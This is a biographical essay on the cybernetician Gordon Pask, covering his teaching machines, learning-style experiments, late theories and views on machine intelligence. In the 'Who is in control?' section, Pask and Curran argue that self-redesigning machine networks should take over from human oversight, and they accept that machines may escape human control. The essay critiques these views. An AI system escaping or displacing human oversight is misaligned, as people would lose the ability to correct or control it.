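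Pask called the bodies of the teacher and the student M-individuals, or mechanical individuals. A computer is also an M-individual. A P-individual, or psychological individual, is an organised set of concepts that one or more M-individuals carry out, much as hardware runs software. P-individuals and M-individuals do not have to match one to one. A student revising alone can put the teacher's questions to herself and answer them, so that two P-individuals converse in one body. Several physicists who share a way of explaining oscillation can form one P-individual. Tilak and colleagues compare this with Maturana's account of living things as organisations that reproduce themselves, though Maturana was concerned with biological processes and Pask with concepts that reproduce themselves.

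An entailment mesh is a map of how topics follow from one another. In the oscillator example, anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third, so the derivations form a loop and none of the three has to come first. A learner using a mesh can start from whichever topic she already knows, whereas a textbook has to put its topics in some order.

Meshes also contain analogies. A circuit with a coil and a capacitor oscillates too, with a period of 2π√(LC), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitance. Inductance corresponds to mass, and the inverse of capacitance corresponds to stiffness. A student who pairs stiffness with capacitance itself will expect a larger capacitor to speed up the oscillation, but it slows it down. Pask called this kind of mistake globetrotting. He used the same word for empty analogies, as when a student says that a termites' nest is like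 an ant hill and an ant hill is like a city, but cannot explain how. The opposite fault is improvidence, as when a student who already understands springs learns about the circuit from scratch.

A weakness of teachback is that two people can agree on something false. Pask's systems partly dealt with this by requiring the learner to build a working model. A circuit built on the wrong analogy will oscillate at the wrong rate, even if teacher and student agree on the analogy. But this works only for topics that someone can model, and it would not help much with a conversation about justice.

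### CASTE and THOUGHTSTICKER

CASTE, the "course assembly system and tutorial environment", implemented the theory in a machine. The Independent dates it to 1972, and the Cybernetics Society describes Scott as instrumental in its development. Before a course began, its designers drew up an entailment structure, a map of the available topics and the ways to derive them. For each topic, they also specified what a learner could do to model or explain it.

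The student then chose a topic as an aim, and one or more easier topics as goals leading to it. He could explore any part of the map for information, watch demonstrations and build models on laboratory equipment, which for probability theory was called STATLAB. The system marked a topic as understood only after he had produced a satisfactory explanation, but it did not have to follow an argument in ordinary English. Pask described such a device as a participant through which the student "talks to himself" under restrictions, so the second P-individual in the conversation was largely the student's own.

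In *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, Pask (1976) tested how much requiring explanations mattered, using a related system called INTUITION. Eleven A-level students who had to explain each topic averaged 96.5 on a written test, while ten others who only had to answer multiple-choice questions correctly averaged 67.7. The first group also spent less time on each topic, 9.3 minutes compared with 12.2. However, the eleven came from one grammar school where timetabling had interfered less than elsewhere. Altogether, 56 students had used INTUITION, and Pask offered the remaining results on request.

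CASTE's weakness was that somebody had to prepare the map in advance. THOUGHTSTICKER, which The Independent dates to 1974, let users map their own ideas, and it suggested new combinations and perspectives. Paul Pangaro, who came to Pask from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with THOUGHTSTICKER for his doctorate at Brunel.

### Holists and serialists

CASTE recorded each student's route, and Pask and Scott noticed that the routes fell into two classes. A serialist worked on one goal at a time and moved on only when certain of it. A holist worked on several goals at once and formed beliefs, often correct ones, about topics not yet reached.

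The difference showed in teachback about the Gandlemullers, an imaginary species with made-up subspecies and body parts. A serialist would say something like "Gandlers have no sprongs". A holist would compare whole groups, saying that more kinds of Gandler than of Plonger had mounds. Some holists made up categories. One explained that the kinds discovered first were gentle and that the aggressive ones found later had fewer mounds. The material did not mention temper or order of discovery, but these invented details worked well as a way of remembering real differences.

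Outside the strict conditions of CASTE, Pask spoke of learning styles. Comprehension learners resemble holists and are good at describing how topics relate. Operation learners resemble serialists and are good at rules and procedures. Versatile students can do both.

The larger of his 1976 experiments had 62 students from two polytechnics. They first studied one subject freely, and from this the experimenters classified 35 as operation learners and 27 as comprehension learners.

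Each student then worked through two programmed texts on other subjects, one written for his own style and one for the opposite style. The experiment took each student 20 to 24 hours, in sessions of five or six hours. The table gives average percentage scores on the retention tests for three of the texts, with each average based on six to nine students.

| Text | Operation learners, matched | Operation learners, mismatched | Comprehension learners, matched | Comprehension learners, mismatched |
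|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandlemullers | 90.9 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 45.6 |
| Operon cycle (gene regulation) | 92.0 | 35.3 | 92.9 | 38.8 |
| Probabilistic inference | 98.0 | 32.8 | 93.7 | 43.0 |

Pask reported that every student did better on the matched text. He also compared real teachback with a dummy version that followed the same routine but required only correct responses. When tested later, groups that had done real teachback scored between 84 and 116 per cent of their earlier marks, compared with 38 to 71 per cent for groups that had done the dummy version.

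The low scores cannot be due to one version being badly written, because the text that suited operation learners was the mismatched text for comprehension learners, and the other way round. But gaps of 45 to 65 points are very large for an educational experiment. Pask's own team wrote the texts, sorted the students and assessed the results, and it dropped the students (under 10 per cent) who adopted no learning strategy. The texts were also extreme cases, while an ordinary lecture mixes overview and detail.

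The polytechnic experiment had no neutral text, so it cannot show whether matching helped or mismatching did harm. Pask's earlier results with CASTE hint that most of the difference came from the harm done by mismatching. Students who chose their own route averaged 52 per cent, compared with 61 for those on a fixed, matched course and about 31 for those on a mismatched one. The best group, at 96 per cent, used a system that recommended suitable routes and kept their uncertainty within limits. Pask had been trying to do much the same for pianists and key-punch operators in the 1950s.

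Later researchers have found matching much less effective. *Cognitive/Learning Styles*, a survey of the field that includes Pask's distinction, finds few robust relationships between style and the best method of instruction. In the best-known criticism, published in 2008, Harold Pashler and colleagues called for experiments that sort learners by style, randomly assign them to teaching methods and show that the best method for one group is not the best for the other. Very few studies had used a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the matching hypothesis. Pask's experiment comes closer to that standard than most, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

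The styles are also hard to measure. Pask's Spy Ring History test, in which students learned how an imaginary spy network grew, took one to two hours. Comprehension scores on it correlated with globetrotting errors at only 0.30, and operation scores with improvidence at 0.26. Nigel Ford devised a shorter questionnaire, but when researchers looked for single questions that separated holists from serialists, they found a different one each time.

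Pask's 1976 paper contains a partial reply. He wrote that the styles were a matter of degree and that understanding any topic required both description and procedure. On this view, matching is a way to get students started, but the aim is to make them versatile. He thought experience with his systems had this effect, though he said only that recent test results were "not at odds" with the idea.

### Contracts, readers and the end of the firm

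Contracts paid for most of this research. The Independent's obituary names the US Air Force, the Ministry of Defence and the Social Science Research Council among the sponsors. The published text also names the Department of Education and Science, but another copy of the obituary has the Department of Employment instead. The firm's teams studied skills, group learning, decision-making and design, all of which a military or civil training department could use.

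Educators took up Pask's work more readily than psychologists did. They could use teachback, or the distinction between holists and serialists, without accepting the rest of the theory. John Daniel wrote an introduction to Pask's work on learning styles for a 1975 book on how students learn. In 2001 Scott was still explaining the theory's uses for course design in *Conversation theory*, an article for educational technologists.

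Pask's work was harder for psychologists to take up, because he used familiar words such as "concept" and "memory" in his own senses and his best evidence came from equipment that few other laboratories had. Pangaro wrote in The Guardian's *Dandy of Cybernetics* that Pask's prose was dense and that listeners often said they had understood a tenth of a lecture. Rivals also disliked his habit of treating their theories as special cases of his own. More widely, according to Scott, cybernetics had declined by the 1970s because specialists took the ideas they wanted and went back to their own subjects, and because American funding moved towards artificial intelligence. Both reasons probably mattered, but Pask could have written more clearly.

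He was still research director in 1979, when he began a year's fellowship at NIAS, a Dutch institute, to work on the "generalization of conversation theory", according to the institute's page *Pask, G*. The Independent gives him thirty years in the post, which would put the end of System Research at about 1983. Neither obituary explains why it closed. A small laboratory that depended on contracts would have been vulnerable whenever one ended, particularly with its director so often abroad. There was still defence interest in this sort of work. Pangaro's own company began working for the Ministry of Defence in 1981 and kept an office in London to continue that work.

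## Last posts, views on machine intelligence and honours, 1980s–1996

System Research closed because it ran out of contracts. Pangaro, in *Brief History of the North American Gordon Pask Archive*, recalls that the Pasks had to give up the large house on Richmond Hill whose basement held the laboratory. The laboratory's equipment included the Team Decision System, a machine funded by the US Army for studying how groups of commanders make choices. Pangaro and Pask spent a whole night untangling its cables while Pask talked about the topology of knots. The machine went to the Architectural Association, a school of architecture in London, where Robin McKinnon-Wood apparently got it working again.

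The firm may have ended or changed its name slightly before 1983. The author's note in Pask and Curran's *Micro Man* (1982) already describes Pask as research director of two other companies, General Systems Research in New York and System Research Developments in Surrey.

### Montreal, Amsterdam and the Architectural Association

Pask kept his chair at Brunel and added several other posts, though accounts differ on their status. Glanville and Scott write that he held two chairs when he died, at Brunel and at the University of Amsterdam. They also list him as a visiting professor at the institute for educational technology at Concordia University in Montreal, and as a special tutor at the Architectural Association. Scott's earlier obituary for The Independent, which MacTutor reproduces, lists all three posts outside Brunel as visiting posts. The list Scott compiled with Glanville is more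 careful and probably more accurate.

The Amsterdam post is the only one with a firm date. On 30 November 1987 Pask gave an inaugural address there called "Conversation and Support". The *Pask Archive* says he took up a guest professorship in "General Andragological Sciences". Andragology, a largely Dutch discipline, concerns helping adults through education and social work. Because Pask gave an inaugural address and kept the post until he died, it was close to a chair, so it may be fair to call him either a guest professor or the holder of a chair.

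The evidence for Concordia is only indirect. The 1982 author's note mentions past appointments in Canada, and Concordia is the only Canadian university in either later list, so Pask had probably worked there by then. The note also calls him a professor at the "London School of Architecture", presumably the Architectural Association. If so, he was teaching there before the Team Decision System arrived, which fits Pangaro's remark that Pask would "again lecture" at the school.

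In Amsterdam Pask joined the research programme "Support, Survival and Culture", directed by Gerard de Zeeuw and Ranulph Glanville. Anne Hayes and Glenn Davidson, two artists who work as ArtStation, spent much of a 1988 fellowship there with him. They describe it in *Pask Present* (Glanville and Müller, 2008), the catalogue of a Vienna exhibition. They used an Atari computer to animate the shapes with which Pask represented concepts, so that a viewer seemed to travel inside them. A year later, at a cybernetics conference in Virginia Beach, they built one of these shapes from paper, inflated it and put Pask inside.

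### Interaction of actors theory

With de Zeeuw, Pask developed interaction of actors theory, his late extension of conversation theory to exchanges without fixed rules, topic, beginning or end. A lesson about springs can stop when teacher and student agree, but two neighbouring communities go on dealing with each other whether or not they agree, and the issues between them keep changing. Scott wrote that Pask hoped for a social cybernetics that would help combat terrorism and oppression, and wanted a society with "unity without uniformity".

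John Adams, who served on the boards of several of Pask's companies, collected notes that appear in *Gordon Pask*, a page in the Cybernetics Society's archive. According to these notes, proving that one thing caused another depends on beginnings and ends, and nobody can demonstrate causality in an interaction that is circular or eternal. In a long feud, for example, each side can point to an earlier offence by the other. An observer who arrives in the middle can describe how the feud keeps going but cannot say who started it.

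Pask also needed the participants to stay different from one another. He and Curran had already satirised the alternative in *Micro Man*, where a "Togetherness" party makes people share their innermost thoughts. By 2026 everyone is alike and conversation has stopped, because nobody has a concept that the others lack. In the later theory, Pask gave each concept a repulsive shell, or carapace, to keep it distinct while it interacted with others.

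The Cybernetics Society's page takes this much further, presenting the theory as consistent with general relativity and as applying to forces of any size, including a "conversation between superstrings". The point about feuds is useful without this extension, which is hard to take seriously as physics. A physical theory has to predict measurable quantities, and it is unclear what measurement would count against a conversation between superstrings.

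Glanville wrote in *And he was magic* (2001) that people who might enjoy Pask found his metaphors and explanations "difficult". Glanville used models that Pask rarely used to show that the main ideas were not difficult. Pangaro wrote in The Guardian that Pask's prose softened in later years, his talks became easier to understand, and he gained a following among social scientists.

The difficulty of testing is probably a more serious problem than the style. Pask had tried out conversation theory on students and published their scores, but an interaction with no end has no final point at which to test the participants. He had also lost the laboratory where he might have looked for another test, and the sponsors who would have wanted to see the results.

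### Maverick machines

Pask's views on machine intelligence follow from his work on conversation. "Artificial Intelligence: A Preface and a Theory" (1976) introduces *Soft Architecture Machines*, a book by Nicholas Negroponte, whose laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Pask visited as a consultant. *Design for an Architecture Machine*, a short web page on the text, describes his proposal as a machine that would collaborate with a human designer. Such a machine would have to make its own proposals and discuss the designer's, so a program that only draws whatever wall an architect specifies would not qualify.

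*Micro Man* is the fullest popular statement of Pask's views. He and Curran mostly wrote as "we", so the opinions are shared. Their main complaint was that ordinary computers do one thing at a time, in a sequence they compared to knots along a piece of string. A conventional controller also finishes each calculation before it acts, and its designer has to decide in advance what data it can receive and what actions it can take. Within those limits it manipulates symbols very well, but only people connect the symbols to anything. Pask and Curran called such computers "mechanical solipsists".

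Their alternative was the maverick machine, which they defined as one that departs from the mainstream of computer development but embodies a valuable principle or invention. Pask's iron threads and Musicolour qualified, as did a computer at the London School of Economics that modelled national economies with coloured fluids. They were most interested in mavericks that broke one or more of the controller's rules, for example by doing several things at once, acting before completing a calculation or having no fixed boundary with their surroundings.

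One kind was a network of electronic threshold modules, like a Perceptron. If every module ran on its own clock, groups of them could synchronise through the signals they exchanged, without a central controller. When a module failed, an idle one could take its place. Pask and Curran compared this to phantom limb pain, which may return through other nerve fibres after a surgeon destroys those responsible for it.

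They explained consciousness in a similar way, as the coordination of potentially independent units, with more coordination meaning more consciousness. A machine could therefore be conscious in principle, and they saw no good reason to assume that a mind must always exist in a human brain. However, they gave no way to measure the coordination, or to tell a conscious network from one that was merely well synchronised.

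### Who is in control?

Pask and Curran thought that machines able to think and converse like people were "still a long way off", but that machine brains might surpass human ones in more and more fields. They called the implications "both exciting and frightening".

Pask and Curran considered two critics at MIT. One, Joseph Weizenbaum, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions and prompts. Alarmed by how many people wanted to confide in it, he argued that machines should not do work that requires understanding between people. Pask and Curran asked whether it would be right to withhold such a program if it helped people. They thought insisting that computers remain tools would mean giving up "some hugely enriching possibilities".

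Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher in artificial intelligence, raised a different problem. The first of the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being. Minsky pointed out that nobody knew how to make a machine recognise a human being, let alone recognise harm. Long before anyone solved this, people might depend on machines that they could not fully understand or control, and the first smart machines might be "psychotic".

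Pask and Curran conceded that this could mean an uncomfortable few years. They suggested that perhaps the only sensible course was to treat computers like other people and assume they meant no harm until proven otherwise. This is a weak answer. People can usually trust strangers because they have long experience of human beings and share many needs with them. They have no such experience of a new kind of machine and don't share many needs with it, and it may already have done harm by the time they learn that it means to.

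Pask and Curran were more persuasive about how people lose control in practice. In the Team Decision System, commanders could choose a strategy with only five seconds left. With half a second left, the machine chose for them, using what it had learned from their earlier choices. Pask and Curran reported that a commander nearly always thought another commander had made the decision. They saw a similar loss of control in programs that write other programs. The person in charge can answer the program's questions and change the specification, but has little idea how the result works. They called the belief that this person stays in control "illusory".

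Pask and Curran thought the change was probably for the best. They argued that people were "neither quick nor clever enough" to maintain the networks on which they were coming to depend, so the networks should repair and redesign themselves. They also welcomed the trend towards machines that reproduce themselves, and thought that trying to stop it was unnecessary and, for most communities, too late.

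They did acknowledge that machines might escape human control and work against human interests. "We do not deny these possibilities, but we believe they can be avoided," they wrote. Their safeguard was a code of four principles, which they imagined a union of information scientists adopting by the year 2000:

- People should continue to share some concepts with one another.
- New concepts should continue to appear.
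- Individuals should have enough privacy to remain distinct.
- Ideas should not harden faster than new ones form.

The book's bleaker scenarios show what happens when a society breaks the code. In one, people live in cells and chatter all day without making a decision. When asked where knowledge is, a cell dweller answers, "In our environment." An archaeologist of the year 2970 notes that human beings were the cheapest components available, especially if engineered to eat less.

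Pask warned of danger but mainly welcomed the machines. His position leaves it unclear who would enforce the code, because he and Curran also wrote that no person or group had a controlling option over the information environment, their name for the whole network of machines. They argued that people could still influence the large-scale rules, much as a physicist can predict how a gas behaves without following each atom. The comparison is limited because the network, unlike a gas, can redesign itself.

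Pask and Curran's argument from power failures has a similar weakness. The electricity supply on the American East Coast had broken down more than once, although its designers claimed to understand it. They took this as a reason to give more control to systems that evolve by themselves, but it could equally be a reason not to depend on systems that nobody understands.

### Pask and the artificial intelligence researchers

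Pangaro wrote in his obituary of Pask that he criticised artificial intelligence politely in public, but privately thought it impoverished and unable to reproduce intelligence. But in *Micro Man*, Pask and Curran wrote that artificial intelligence "holds limitless possibilities". These views are compatible if Pask objected to the methods of the time and not to the goal, as his complaints about serial computing suggest.

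The best-known summary of Pask's position, that "intelligence resides in interaction, not inside a head or box", is Pangaro's wording. It is close to what Pask and Curran wrote about coordination, except that their independent units could all belong to one network of machines, which would put the interaction inside a box.

Pangaro also sensed a rivalry between Pask and Minsky. Once, when Pask was staying at Minsky's house, he showed Pangaro a draft by Minsky called "Consciousness". Pask had already written a paper with the same title. Pangaro looked for mechanisms in the draft and found none. Pask smiled and said that he had given Minsky a copy of his own paper earlier that day. Pangaro was Pask's devoted student, so his account is not neutral.

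Pask wrote *Calculator Saturnalia* (1980), a book of calculator games, with Glanville and Mike Robinson. For it he drew the Eureka, a "pocket calculator" standing on Corinthian columns, with a roulette wheel and a weather vane to supply random numbers. Elizabeth Pask pointed out that Eureka was also a brand of toilet seat. Pangaro reads the drawing as a savage satire of artificial intelligence, though it works just as well as a joke about calculators.

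In the 1990s Pask became involved in plans for self-organising archives of knowledge on the internet. Luis Rocha, in *Obituary for Professor Gordon Pask*, reports that Pask found the internet frustratingly underused as a tool for knowledge. He thought it lacked the conflict that drives people who disagree to form new concepts. It also lacked the material constraint that his iron threads had in abundance.

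### Honours and death

Pask's honours came mainly from cyberneticians. He was president of the Cybernetics Society in Britain and, in 1974, of the Society for General Systems Research. The American Society for Cybernetics gave him its Wiener Gold Medal in 1984, and the Austrian Society for Cybernetic Studies made him its first honorary member. According to Glanville and Scott, the medal and the honorary membership meant the most to him. They do not date the membership, but the certificate hung on his study wall in Richmond before he moved to Clapham, where Pangaro photographed him in about 1990.

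Institutions outside cybernetics also recognised Pask. He was a fellow of the British Psychological Society and the Royal Statistical Society, and in 1995 Cambridge awarded him an ScD, a higher doctorate like his DSc from the Open University.

By then he was seriously ill. In his later years he had followed his wife into the Roman Catholic Church. He also went on writing, and one of his last works was *Flaxman Lowe*, a novel about consulting detectives in which some of the main characters are ghosts. He died at the London Clinic on 28 March 1996, aged 67. The Guardian gives the date as 29 March, but Scott, Glanville and Rocha all give 28 March.

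### The archives and later uses of his ideas

Pask's will provided for two archives. His daughter Amanda Heitler and her husband looked after the European one until it grew too large for a family to keep. Glanville introduced her to the Heinz von Foerster Society, and the archive opened at the University of Vienna in November 2007. Pangaro kept the North American one, with some 130 papers, in a New York hallway, where it blocked an exit. He had given up his SAKI machines during a move, partly because they smelled of decaying electronics and dead insects. He had at most one switch from Musicolour, which Pask's team had taken apart to build later machines.

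Pangaro received at most a dozen requests a year in the early days of the web. The questions later shifted from technical to architectural, and came more from historians than practitioners. Artists and engineers have nevertheless built things that relate to Pask's ideas, and the 2008 exhibition in Vienna included several.

Axon Technologies, which said it had never heard of Pask, made the device closest to his iron threads. It is a computer memory in which a voltage grows a metal thread between two electrodes, closing a circuit, and the opposite voltage makes the thread recede. In *Micro Man* Pask and Curran had predicted a future for such materials if someone could make them small enough. Axon's device works at the scale of nanometres and switches in nanoseconds, so they were right about size. But it stores data for conventional computers and does not grow new senses, so it neither supports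 nor weakens Pask's most ambitious claim. Glanville saw the device as an example of ideas leaking from cybernetics into other fields, though independent invention seems more likely.

Ruairi Glynn's *Performative Ecologies* (2007–08) was closer to *Colloquy of Mobiles*. Three robots danced and used facial recognition to judge which dances held visitors' attention. They dropped the dances that failed, varied those that succeeded and taught each other the best ones. Glynn describes the work as a conversation, which is debatable because the robots had a fixed goal and could not discuss it with anyone.

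Architects and designers have also taken up the theory. *The Origins of Design Cybernetics* (Werner, 2019) traces design cybernetics to conversation theory and treats designing as a conversation between designers, their subject and the thing they are making. *Reclaiming Machine Intelligence* (Temizel, 2022), a doctoral thesis, groups attempts since the 1950s to build architectural machines and environments inspired by cybernetics as a "Paskian School". These projects show continuing interest, although the grouping is Temizel's own.

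*Cybernetics, interactivity and conversation* (Claeys and Roobaert, 2022) connects Pask's experiments with the present relationship between human designers and machines that use artificial intelligence. As a historical review, it can show where the idea of the machine as a design partner came from, but not whether any current program is one. Pask would test that by having the program teach its design back to the architect.
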